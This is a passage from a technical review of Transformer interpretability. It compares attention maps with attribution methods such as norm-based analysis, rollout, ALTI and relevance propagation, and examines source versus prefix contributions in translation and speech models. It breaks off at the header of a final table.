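With several heads and layers, attention weights can differ even more from contributions. Two heads may both put a weight of 0.5 on a word, but if one adds (1, 0) to the result and the other adds (−1, 0), the word contributes nothing overall. Averaging the heads' weights would still give 0.5. Higher layers attend to states that already mix information from several words, so their weights are less and less informative about the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural. They compared its attention weights with the effect of replacing each word with an unknown-word token. The rank correlation was 0.69 for the first layer,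 −0.11 for the third and 0.29 for the last.

After attention, a feed-forward network transforms the state at each position separately, and it can amplify or erase what attention brought in. Suppose attention brings in (1, 0) from one word and (0, 1) from another, so the state is (1, 1). If the feed-forward network adds (2, −1), the state becomes (3, 0) and no longer contains the component from the second word.

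### Weight on end-of-sentence tokens

Attention weights must add up to one, even when no token is useful to a head. In many heads, the spare weight goes to full stops and special tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's separator token got large weights but had short vectors, so it contributed little. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. They saw the same pattern for the end-of-sentence token in a German-to-English translation model.

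Ferrando and colleagues found that when the end-of-sentence token received more cross-attention weight in their translation models, a larger share of the result came through the residual connection, which carries information from the prefix. They conclude that the model uses this token to skip the source.

This interpretation is reasonable, but part of the correlation is arithmetic. Suppose the residual connection carries 1.8, the end-of-sentence token has a value of 0 and a source word has a value of 2. With a weight of 0.9 on the end-of-sentence token and 0.1 on the source word, attention adds only 0.2, and the residual connection supplies 90% of the total. With all the weight on the source word, attention adds 2, and the residual connection supplies 47%. Any model with a near-zero vector at the end-of-sentence token would show this pattern, whether or not it had learned to skip the source.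 Either way, high attention weights on that token don't mean that the model drew much information from it.

### Norm-based analysis

The simplest correction is to multiply each weight by the size of what it weights. The output of an attention head is a sum with one term per position, and Kobayashi and colleagues take the length, or norm, of each term as its contribution:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad \text{contribution of } j = \lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$$

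Here $f$ turns the hidden state $x_j$ into a value vector and applies the head's output matrix. For a layer with several heads, the method adds a position's terms from all the heads before taking the length of the sum, so terms that point in opposite directions can cancel. In the opening example, the method gives 0.08 and 0.40. In the paper's translation model, the corrected scores matched human word alignments better than the attention weights did.

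This deals with the size of the value vectors, the end-of-sentence tokens and the combination of heads within a layer. It still ignores the residual connection. A second paper, by Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, adds the residual connection and layer normalisation to the sum. It then asks how much of each new state came from other positions, as opposed to the position's own previous state. For the standard BERT model, the average depends greatly on what the calculation includes:

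| Calculation | Share from other positions |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97% |
| Vector lengths, attention only | 85% |
| Attention weights, with half the total fixed for the residual connection | 49% |
| Vector lengths, with the residual connection | 22% |
| Vector lengths, with the residual connection and normalisation | 19% |

BERT mostly keeps each state at every layer, although someone looking only at the attention weights would think it replaces each one almost completely. The percentages vary widely around the average, from 1% to 61%. BERT may also be an extreme case, because it learns by filling in missing words. Most words in its input aren't missing, so keeping their states largely intact suits the task. A translation encoder trains on a different task, so these percentages may not apply to it.

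Norm-based analysis measures the length of each term but not its direction, so it can't show whether the terms from two positions cancel out. It also covers one layer at a time, so its scores apply to hidden states rather than words.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed, deals with the layers. It treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. To get from a state in a high layer back to an input word, it multiplies the proportions along each path and adds up all the paths. This is the same as multiplying the layers' attention matrices. To allow for the residual connection, rollout first averages each matrix with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

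$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Take two tokens and two layers. In the first layer, the first token gives weights of 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the second token, and the second token gives 0.2 to the first and 0.8 to itself. In the second layer, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 for the first token, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the second. Averaging with the identity matrix and multiplying gives

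$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.52 & 0.48 \\ 0.275 & 0.725 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row describes the first token's final state. That token's raw weights in the second layer were 0.2 and 0.8, but rollout attributes 52% of the state to the first token and 48% to the second.

In the verb experiment, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with word replacement from 0.29 to 0.71. Attention flow, a slower alternative that treats the weights as capacities of pipes and finds the maximum flow through them, reached 0.70. But on a film review classifier, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with gradients only from 0.09 to 0.13. Rollout also did badly in the later tests on BERT and LLaMa 2, so the verb result seems to be the exception.

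One reason may be that rollout still uses raw weights, so it doesn't correct for the size of value vectors. The token with a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1 would still look four times as important as the other token. You et al. object to this and to the omission of feed-forward networks. They also say that rollout ignores residual connections, which is true of the formula they give but not of the original method.

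The equal split for the residual connection is a further problem, because the error grows with depth. Rollout implies that a BERT state keeps about 51% of itself at each layer, while the norm-based figure is 81%. Over twelve layers, the part of a word's information that never leaves its own position would be 0.03% of the total with the first figure and 8% with the second. (These are rough numbers, since they assume the same share at every layer.)

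Abnar and Zuidema warn that they make "many simplifying assumptions". They also note that early tokens in a decoder accumulate weight over the layers simply because more positions can attend to them, and they recommend correcting for this bias before using rollout on a decoder. Rollout also has no rule for cross-attention, where the states of one sequence flow into another.

### Weighting attention by gradients

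Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, supply such a rule and change the weights as well. They multiply each attention weight by its gradient, set negative results to zero and average over the heads:

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad \nabla A = \frac{\partial q}{\partial A}$$

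The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over heads and $q$ is the output to explain. If $q$ is the output of the opening example, its gradient with respect to each weight is the value at that position, 0.1 or 2.0. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.08 and 0.40, as norm-based analysis does. In a full model, the gradient also passes through all the later layers, including the feed-forward networks, so the scores reflect how those layers use the information. The scores also differ between candidate outputs, unlike raw weights and rollout.

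The method then keeps three matrices as it moves up through the model. $R^{ee}$ records how encoder tokens influence one another, $R^{dd}$ does the same for decoder tokens, and $R^{de}$ records how encoder tokens influence decoder tokens. The first two start as identity matrices and the third starts at zero. The updates are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{encoder self-attention:} \quad & R^{ee} \leftarrow R^{ee} + \bar{A} R^{ee} \\
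\text{decoder self-attention:} \quad & R^{dd} \leftarrow R^{dd} + \bar{A} R^{dd}, \quad R^{de} \leftarrow R^{de} + \bar{A} R^{de} \\
\text{cross-attention:} \quad & R^{de} \leftarrow R^{de} + (\bar{R}^{dd})^\top \bar{A}\, \bar{R}^{ee}
\end{aligned}$$

The second decoder update is needed because decoder tokens already carry information from the encoder when they attend to one another. In the cross-attention rule, $\bar{R}$ is $R$ rescaled so that everything a token gathered from self-attention totals 1, the same as its weight for itself. Like rollout, this assumes an equal split between a token and its context. Setting negative results to zero also prevents heads from cancelling each other. If a position contributes 1 through one head and −1 through another, the average is 0.5 rather than 0.

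The encoder-decoder that Chefer and colleagues tested was DETR, which finds objects in images. They turned each method's scores into an outline of the detected object and compared it with outlines drawn by people. Their new method had an average precision of 13.1 out of 100, against 7.2 for an earlier method of theirs, 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. But the earlier method and rollout weren't designed for cross-attention, so they had to be adapted, using only the last cross-attention map. The test measures plausibility, and it doesn't show how well the rules work for translation. *GMAR* (2025) also combines gradients with rollout, but it too is for images.

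### ALTI

ALTI keeps rollout's multiplication of layers but replaces the attention weights. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, start from the 2021 norm-based analysis, which writes each new state $\tilde{x}_i$ as a sum of vectors $T_i(x_j)$, one for each position, plus a bias. A position's own vector includes the residual connection. They then score each vector by how close it is to the whole sum:

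$$c_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{x}_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{x}_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\big)}$$

The bars with a subscript of 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's components. The distance between a vector of zeros and the new state equals the state's length, so a vector of zeros scores zero. A vector equal to the new state has a distance of zero and gets the highest possible score. The denominator makes the shares add up to one.

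Suppose two positions supply (3, 3) and (−2, 0), so the new state is (1, 3), with an L1 norm of 4. The L1 distances from the two vectors to the new state are 2 and 6, so ALTI gives them scores of 2 and 0, and the first position gets 100%. By Euclidean length alone, the first position would get 68% and the second 32%, although the second vector points away from the result. ALTI avoids crediting a vector for opposing the result, but removing the second position would change the new state's first component from 1 to 3, an effect that the score of 0 doesn't show.

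Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for using distances. Hidden states in a Transformer tend to point in similar directions while the vectors that form them are more spread out, so direction matters. A few components also have very large values, and ordinary lengths square them. Their experiments on BERT compare the alternatives. They removed the tokens with the highest scores from short film reviews and measured how much the predicted probability fell, so higher is better:

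| Layer scores | Fall in probability |
|---|---|
| Attention weights (rollout) | 0.074 |
| Vector lengths | 0.134 |
| Vector lengths, with the normalisation after the feed-forward network (Globenc) | 0.174 |
| Distances, with squared components | 0.300 |
| Distances, with absolute values (ALTI) | 0.317 |

All five methods multiply the layers in the same way, so their results differ because of the scores within each layer. Replacing lengths with distances had by far the largest effect. This supports the claim that direction matters, but the distance formula also sets weak scores to zero, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

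### Joining source and prefix

A decoder layer draws on both the encoder states and the target prefix, so attributing its output takes an extra step. The residual connection around cross-attention carries the output of the decoder's self-attention, and so everything that comes from the prefix at that layer. ALTI+, from *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, therefore applies the ALTI formula to cross-attention, with one vector for each encoder state and one for the residual connection. It then divides the residual connection's share among the prefix tokens according to their shares in self-attention.

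Suppose two encoder states contribute 0.45 and 0.15 of a decoder layer's result, and the residual connection contributes 0.40. If self-attention divides the residual share 25% to 75% between two prefix tokens, they contribute 0.10 and 0.30. Each encoder state mixes information from both source words, so its share must also be divided between them. If the first state is 70% first word and 30% second word, and the second state is 40% and 60%, the words contribute 0.375 and 0.225. The four shares add up to one, with 60% from the source and 40% from the prefix.

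With several decoder layers, the prefix states at one layer already contain source information from the layers below. ALTI+ therefore passes part of the prefix's share on to the source:

$$R^{(l)}_{\text{source}} = C^{(l)}_{\text{prefix}}\, R^{(l-1)}_{\text{source}} + C^{(l)}_{\text{encoder}}\, C^{\text{enc}}, \qquad R_{\text{prefix}} = C^{(L)}_{\text{prefix}} \cdots C^{(1)}_{\text{prefix}}$$

Here $C^{(l)}_{\text{prefix}}$ and $C^{(l)}_{\text{encoder}}$ contain the shares of the prefix tokens and encoder states at decoder layer $l$, and $C^{\text{enc}}$ contains the shares of source words in the final encoder states. At the first layer, only the second term applies.

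Because the prefix's share is a product, small errors in each layer can have a large effect. If the prefix gets 80% at each of six layers, its final share is 26%, but if it gets 90%, its final share is 53%. An error of ten percentage points per layer would therefore be enough to change whether the model appears to have relied mainly on its source. Ferrando and colleagues use the final shares to study hallucinations, which are translations unrelated to the source, but the shares are only as reliable as the formula used for each layer.

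ALTI+ leaves out the feed-forward networks in both encoder and decoder. It also stops at the last hidden state, before the model computes logits, so it can't show why the model produced "votre" rather than "ton". ALTI-Logit, a successor described in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, explains a logit by splitting it into contributions from each attention and feed-forward block. It traces the attention contributions back to input tokens, but leaves the feed-forward contributions assigned to their blocks. That 2025 paper extends ALTI-Logit to LLaMa models, but these are decoder-only, like the models the method was originally developed for.

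### Attention or attribution?

The corrections differ in which causes they treat and in what they explain:

| Method | Size of value vectors | Residual connection | Mixing in earlier layers | Feed-forward networks | Explained quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-based, 2020 | Measured | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Output of one attention step |
| Norm-based, 2021 | Measured | Measured | Omitted | Omitted | State after attention in one layer |
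| Rollout | Omitted | Fixed at half | Included | Omitted | No particular value |
| Chefer and colleagues | Through gradients | Fixed | Included | Through gradients | A chosen output |
| ALTI and ALTI+ | Measured | Measured | Included | Omitted | Final hidden state |

Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, does take each layer's feed-forward network into account.

All of these methods except rollout fit the definition of an attribution method. Norm-based analysis scores a hidden state, explains the output of an attention step, and represents absence by removing one term from the sum without changing the weights. In the opening example, its scores of 0.08 and 0.40 equal the relevances CP-LRP would assign. Kobayashi and colleagues also compared attention weights with gradients in 2020. The gradient of a weighted sum with respect to one of its vectors is just that vector's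 weight, so a plain gradient, like an attention map, does not account for the vector's size.

Rollout is harder to classify. It combines attention weights without accounting for the value of any state or logit, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* groups both it and ALTI under attention-based methods. Two papers from 2026 treat rollout as a description of attention, which is defensible but gives up the claim that the scores explain a prediction. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, terms like "information flow" refer only to what the rollout matrix encodes, not to how the hidden states change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* uses rollout because it stays close to the model's own routing of information, and notes that it gives the same scores whichever class has the highest logit.

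Even a corrected weight doesn't measure how the output would change if a position were masked, because masking shifts that position's weight to the others, as in the earlier comparison with CP-LRP. Masking the first position in the opening example would raise the output from 0.48 to 2.0, although that position contributed only 0.08. Similarly, norm-based analysis and ALTI+ assign almost no contribution to end-of-sentence tokens because these tokens have such short vectors, but masking one would shift its weight to the source words and could change the output a lot.

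## How closely do attention maps agree with attribution maps in trained models?

Researchers have measured how far attention weights differ from contributions in practice by computing both for the same trained model. The first comparisons used text classifiers, and the results started a dispute about whether attention explains a model's predictions at all.

### Correlations in text classifiers

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained recurrent networks with one attention step to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, so they compared them with leave-one-out scores and with the size of each word's gradient. They held the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does, when computing the gradients.

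They measured agreement with Kendall's τ (tau), which looks at every pair of words and asks whether the two methods rank them in the same order. It is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree half the time and −1 if they never do. These are some of the averages, with a range where the predicted classes differ:

| Dataset | Gradients | Leave-one-out | Gradients, no context mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
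| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the two methods agree on the order of just over two thirds of word pairs. The average correlation was positive on every dataset, if often weak, although *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the finding as no consistent correlation. Unimportant words ranked in a nearly random order could lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

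The last column comes from models whose encoder processes each word separately, so each hidden state contains information about only one word. Agreement is much higher in these models, which suggests that context mixing causes much of the disagreement in the others. But part of the improvement is arithmetic, because with no mixing and fixed attention weights, a word's gradient is its attention weight times a factor that depends on the word.

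Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied an easier test. They checked only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states that attention averages, not the original words. They removed a state by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others. Removing the state with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the predicted class, although these models typically attended to ten or fewer sentences.

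Serrano and Smith removed states one by one, in order of attention weight, until the predicted class changed. They also ranked states by the gradient of the prediction with respect to each attention weight, which reflects how the state at that position would affect the output. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention in at least 1.6 times as many documents as it needed more. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith suggest that recurrent encoders spread the evidence over many states, so no small group decides the outcome. They conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

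### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also expected that if attention explains a prediction, changing the weights should change the prediction. In one negative film review, the model gave a lot of weight to "waste". They found other weights that favoured words such as "was" and left the output at 0.01, where 0 is fully negative. They looked for such alternatives by shuffling each text's weights 100 times, and by searching for the most different weights that kept the change in output within a small threshold. Both methods often found them. The main exception was records the model classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few words are enough to indicate the diagnosis.

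In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the correlation results but reject this second argument. They point out that a trained component computes the weights, and that Jain and Wallace replaced them separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. They also argue that attention provides an explanation, which need not be the only one. An average long film review has 179 tokens, so a binary classifier reduces 179 weights to a single number, and many sets of weights will give the same result. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) similarly notes that redistributing weight among the same words can produce infinitely many alternatives.

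Suppose three hidden states would give outputs of 4, 2 and 0 if each had all the attention. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give an output of 2, which comes entirely from the first state. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 also give 2, but it comes entirely from the second state. CP-LRP scores would change as completely as the attention map did. This change would be correct, because the model would be doing a different calculation. The existence of alternative weights therefore doesn't show that the original map was wrong about the original calculation.

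Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested models that were forced to give every position equal weight. On news articles, F1 (a measure of accuracy) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so they dropped that dataset, reasoning that attention can't explain much where the model doesn't need it. They then trained complete models to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. On long film reviews, one such model matched the original's F1, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its attention weights and the original ones was 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.69. This result answers their objection to Jain and Wallace, at least for that dataset, although they found that Jain and Wallace's search had exaggerated how easily attention can change.

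Their last test gave each set of weights to a simple network that reads every word in isolation. On long film reviews, the network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights evidently pick out informative words, but this doesn't prove that the original model relied on those words. The model trained to attend differently may attend to states that carry information from elsewhere in the text. Its weights would then be useless to the simple network, even if they described that model's own calculation well.

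The two papers disagree partly about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace want to know which words are responsible for a prediction, so they see a reason to distrust an attention map when a very different one gives the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this depends on whether the explanation is meant to be plausible or faithful. In their view, alternative maps are no objection to a plausible explanation, which people have to judge. They do see value in testing alternative weights when the goal is faithfulness, and they say the alternatives they found should make researchers cautious. The two papers are therefore much closer than their titles suggest on whether attention shows what a model used.

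### Changing attention in a translation model

Jain and Wallace left sequence-to-sequence models to future work. Serrano and Smith's test doesn't carry over easily to translation, because a translation model chooses among thousands of words and almost any change might alter its choice. In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) instead counted how often a model still chose the same word after they changed its attention. They trained a German-to-English recurrent model and changed its attention at one output step at a time, keeping the words already generated fixed. In one sentence, the model attended mostly to "verfügbar" when it wrote "accessible", but it still wrote "accessible" when they moved most of the attention weight to "alle" (everyone).

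They counted function words, such as "the" and "is", separately from content words:

| Change to the attention weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 33% | 6% |
| Made equal | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of these three | 68% | 21% |
| All set to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Only the largest kept | 71% | 83% |

Function words made up 68% of the output, so about 53% of all tokens stayed the same under at least one of the three main changes to the attention weights. The true figure could be higher, since other weights might also have left the output unchanged. Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention can't reliably explain the model's decisions.

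The results for content words support attention fairly well. Nearly four fifths of these words changed under all three alternatives, while 83% stayed the same when the model could use only the most attended position. The words that stayed the same under an alternative are weaker evidence against attention than they seem, because equal weights don't point to a different word, and neighbouring states still carry information about "verfügbar" after the state at that position is removed.

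Moradi and colleagues note that function words depend more on the prefix, so a map of the source can't explain them well. The model still needs some source information to produce them, because when all attention weights were set to zero, the comma was the only function word it kept predicting. It also kept predicting the end-of-sentence token in 94% of cases, so Moradi and colleagues warn against using attention to find out why a translation stops too early, as in Ding and colleagues' example of the missing "house".

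In *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Moradi and colleagues measure faithfulness by whether a model's predictions change when the attention weights that matter most to them are changed. They also propose a training objective that improves this measure without reducing translation quality. Their 2019 paper left the comparison with gradient-based attribution scores for future work.

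### Cross-attention in speech models

Papi and colleagues compared cross-attention with attribution maps in three models that transcribe or translate speech. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, only transcribes English. The other two, with 474 million and 878 million, transcribe English and Italian and translate between them. The test recordings came from the European Parliament.

For every output token, they computed one SPES map of the spectrogram and another of the encoder's final states. For the second map, they set random states to zero and measured the change in the output probabilities. Both maps use 20,000 masked versions of each recording. For the smallest model, computing the maps took about 27 hours, while producing the transcripts and attention weights took two and a half minutes, so a faster substitute for the maps would be useful.

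They kept only the highest SPES score in each time step, because a spectrogram has a frequency axis and attention doesn't. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two maps, which is 1 when one map is an increasing linear function of the other and 0 when there is no linear relationship. They preferred it to rank correlations like τ because many scores are near zero and their order is arbitrary.

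In the smallest model, individual heads had correlations with the input map of between −0.02 and 0.52. Averaging the heads within each layer gave 0.11, 0.18, 0.44, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.59 from the first layer to the sixth. The average in the last layer was better than any single head. A researcher who plotted the first layer would therefore reach a very different conclusion from one who plotted the last. In the largest model, the correlation peaked between the eighth and tenth of its twelve layers. Averaging over all heads and layers was usually best or close to it:

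| Task | Parameters (millions) | Correlation with input map | Correlation with encoder-state map |
|---|---|---|---|
| English transcription | 125 | 0.577 | 0.752 |
| English transcription | 474 | 0.633 | 0.706 |
| English transcription | 878 | 0.621 | 0.718 |
| Italian transcription | 474 | 0.539 | 0.594 |
| Italian transcription | 878 | 0.544 | 0.573 |
| English to Italian | 474 | 0.549 | 0.659 |
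| English to Italian | 878 | 0.551 | 0.683 |
| Italian to English | 474 | 0.485 | 0.519 |
| Italian to English | 878 | 0.492 | 0.633 |

Two encoder-state averages for the largest model, 0.573 and 0.633, may have been swapped. In the model's other two rows, the average is 0.015 to 0.02 above the best single layer. In these two rows, one average is 0.046 below its row's best single layer and the other is 0.08 above. Swapping them would restore the pattern.

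These correlations look higher than those of Jain and Wallace, but Pearson correlation and τ have different scales. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a Pearson correlation of 0.58 would correspond to a τ of about 0.39, close to the 0.37 for long film reviews. Real maps aren't normally distributed, so this is only a rough guide.

### Does cross-attention capture half of the relevance?

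Papi and colleagues write that cross-attention captures about 50% of the input's relevance, or 49% to 63% in the larger models, and at best 52% to 75% of the encoder states' relevance. These percentages are the correlations in the table, multiplied by 100 and rounded.

A correlation isn't a percentage of anything. The share of one map's variance that a straight-line function of the other can predict is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 means a quarter, and half would need a correlation of 0.71. Squaring the published figures gives roughly 24% to 40% for the input and 27% to 57% for the encoder states. (This is approximate, because the published figures are averages over recordings.)

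Even the squared correlation isn't a share of relevance. Suppose a token has attention weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 over four time steps, and attribution scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.58, almost the same as for the smallest model, and its square is 0.33. Yet 80% of the attention is on the two relevant steps, and the most attended step has 50% of the total attribution. Any of these numbers could be read as the amount that attention "captures". The experiments support the more modest claim that the two maps have a moderate to strong linear relationship.

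### Inferring context mixing from two comparisons

Cross-attention averages encoder states, so context mixing in the encoder should lower its correlation with the input attribution map but not with the encoder-state attribution map. Papi and colleagues estimate this effect from the gap between the two correlations. The encoder-state correlation is higher in every row, by 0.03 to 0.18, as expected from context mixing.

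They put the effect at 6.6% to 16.7%, but those figures match only the 474-million-parameter model, when each gap is divided by the encoder-state correlation. The same calculation for all nine rows gives about 5% to 23%.

The gap may also have other causes, because the two reference maps differ in more than their position in the model. SPES masks patches of the spectrogram, and its scores must then be compressed to one per time step, while the other method removes whole states and needs no compression. In a preliminary test on the smallest model, compressing with a maximum instead of an average raised the correlation from 0.459 to 0.572, a larger difference than most of the gaps in the table. The direction of the gap is consistent with context mixing, but its size is too uncertain to measure how much mixing occurs.

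### What if the reference map is wrong?

A low correlation shows that two maps differ, but not which one is wrong. Jain and Wallace say that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, and Papi and colleagues call SPES a "silver reference". If the errors in the attention map and in the reference map are unrelated, then

$$r_{\text{attention, reference}} = r_{\text{attention, truth}} \times r_{\text{reference, truth}}$$

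If attention had a correlation of 0.8 with the truth and the reference had 0.7, their correlation with each other could be only 0.56, even though attention was more accurate. Attribution methods also often disagree with one another. For example, AttnLRP and leave-one-out scores disagreed in tests on BERT by You and colleagues.

Papi and colleagues therefore also tested the maps by removing the highest-scoring parts of the input and measuring how much the transcription errors increased, so a higher result is better. In the smallest model, the full SPES map scored 91.3, the SPES map with one score per time step scored 52.9 and cross-attention scored 41.2. This suggests that SPES is the better guide, although the test may favour it because both remove parts of the spectrogram in similar ways. Most of the 50.1-point gap between the full SPES map and attention comes from losing the frequency axis,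 which no attention map could show. When both methods give one score per time step, attention is 11.7 points behind.

Agreement can also mislead, because transcribed words follow the order of the speech, so any two maps that place each word at roughly the right moment will look alike. Papi and colleagues don't compare attention with a map based only on this timing, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.58 reflects word order rather than what the model used.

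## How much of an output comes from the source and how much from the words already written?

The correlations in the previous section compare how two maps spread importance over the source, but not how much the source mattered relative to the prefix. This matters because a translation model that relies too heavily on its own prefix can hallucinate, producing a fluent translation that has little to do with the source.

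Cross-attention weights can't measure the balance between the source and the words already written, because they always add up to one over the source words, however little the source contributes. Suppose a decoder state is 10 before cross-attention, and the model gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two source words. If both words have a value of 10, attention adds 10 and the source supplies half of the new state. If both have a value of 0.1, the weights are the same, but attention adds only 0.1 and the source supplies about 1%.

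### Turning relevance into shares

Relevance propagation suits this question because of conservation, which makes the scores of all the source and prefix tokens add up to the explained logit. Voita and colleagues turn these scores into proportions of the logit. If $R_t(x_i)$ and $R_t(y_j)$ are the resulting scores of source token $i$ and prefix token $j$ at output step $t$, then

$$R_t(\text{source}) = \sum_i R_t(x_i), \qquad R_t(\text{prefix}) = \sum_{j<t} R_t(y_j), \qquad R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

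If a logit of 3 divides into 1.5 and 0.9 for two source words and 0.6 for the prefix, the source share is 80%. Shares can be averaged over many sentences or compared between models, whatever the size of the logits. Leave-one-out scores don't allow this, because they have no fixed total.

But negative contributions would distort the proportions. If the source contributed 5 and the prefix −1, the logit would be 4 and the shares would be 125% and −25%. Voita and colleagues avoid this by counting only positive contributions, with the alpha-beta rule described earlier.

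### Source share in English-to-French models

Voita and colleagues trained standard Transformers on random subsets of 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs from an English-French corpus. They averaged the shares over 1,000 test pairs that all had the same source length and the same output length, for example 20 source tokens and 23 output tokens. Most of their results come from the model trained on 1 million pairs.

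In that model, the source share fell as the translation progressed, and it dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. They attribute this to the longer prefix, which leaves less doubt about which source words to use next but requires the model to do more to keep the sentence fluent. The growing prefix could also lower the source share simply by adding tokens. If every available token had equal relevance, the source share would fall from 95% at the second output token, when the prefix has 1 token, to 48% at the last, when it has 22.

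But the source share doesn't always decline. *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2021) applied the same method to language pairs with little training data. The share fell when the models translated from English but stayed roughly level when they translated into English.

Voita and colleagues also found that the source's end-of-sentence token contributed far more to the translation than any other source token, and that the two tokens before it contributed more than average. They suggest that the model uses these tokens to estimate how far away the end is, or to pick up the tone of the sentence. Relevance was most spread out over the source about two thirds of the way through the translation. It spread out again when the model produced the final punctuation mark and the end-of-sentence token, so the model seems to need evidence from the whole sentence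 to decide when to stop.

They then gave the model three kinds of prefix. The source share was higher with the model's own translations than with human translations, and the relevance was concentrated on fewer source words. This may be because model translations are simpler and follow the source more closely. With prefixes from unrelated French sentences, the source share dropped at every position, even after a single wrong token. The score is always computed for the token the model now ranks highest, which after an unrelated prefix may simply be a good continuation of the wrong sentence.

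### Changing the training

During ordinary training, a model predicts each word from a correct prefix, but when it translates, it predicts from its own prefix, which may contain errors. This mismatch is called exposure bias, and earlier work had linked it to hallucinations. Voita and colleagues used source shares to test whether exposure bias makes a model rely too much on its prefix.

They compared ordinary training with two alternatives. Minimum risk training has the model produce whole translations and penalises it according to how far they are from the human one. Word dropout replaces 10% of the tokens with random ones during training, on either the source side or the target side. These were the changes in source share relative to ordinary training:

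| Training method | With the model's own prefixes | With unrelated prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum risk training | Higher | Highest of all |
| Word dropout, target side | Higher | Higher |
| Word dropout, source side | About the same | Lower |

The results fit the hypothesis, since both methods that expose the model to imperfect prefixes made it rely more on the source. The dropout results also have a simpler explanation, which is that a model learns to rely less on an input that is often corrupted.

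More training data also raised the source share and concentrated relevance on fewer source words. Tourni and Wijaya (2023) used the same method in *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* on models that translate between English and French, Gujarati or Kazakh. They report the opposite, with high source shares in the models trained on less data. Unlike Voita and colleagues, they started from pretrained language models, which may explain the difference.

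Tourni and Wijaya also conclude that back-translation, which creates training pairs by machine-translating text in one language, increases the influence of the source. That holds for French and Kazakh, but for Gujarati the model trained only on back-translated data had the lowest source share. The Gujarati models barely worked, scoring between 0.4 and 2.65 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. A model can have a high source share and still translate badly, because the share only describes where the relevance came from.

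Both papers found that the shares change direction during training. In the first stage that Voita and colleagues identify, the source share falls and the model concentrates on fewer tokens. In the second, the source share rises and the model draws on more of the context. In the third, the source share falls again, but slowly. By about 20,000 training batches, the distribution of relevance over tokens was already very close to its final form.

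### How much do the shares depend on the rule?

Voita and colleagues chose their settings for alpha and beta after looking at heat maps, as described earlier. The choice can change the shares a great deal. Suppose a logit of 4 is the sum of 5 and −3 from two source words and 2 from the prefix. Three rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | Source share | Prefix share |
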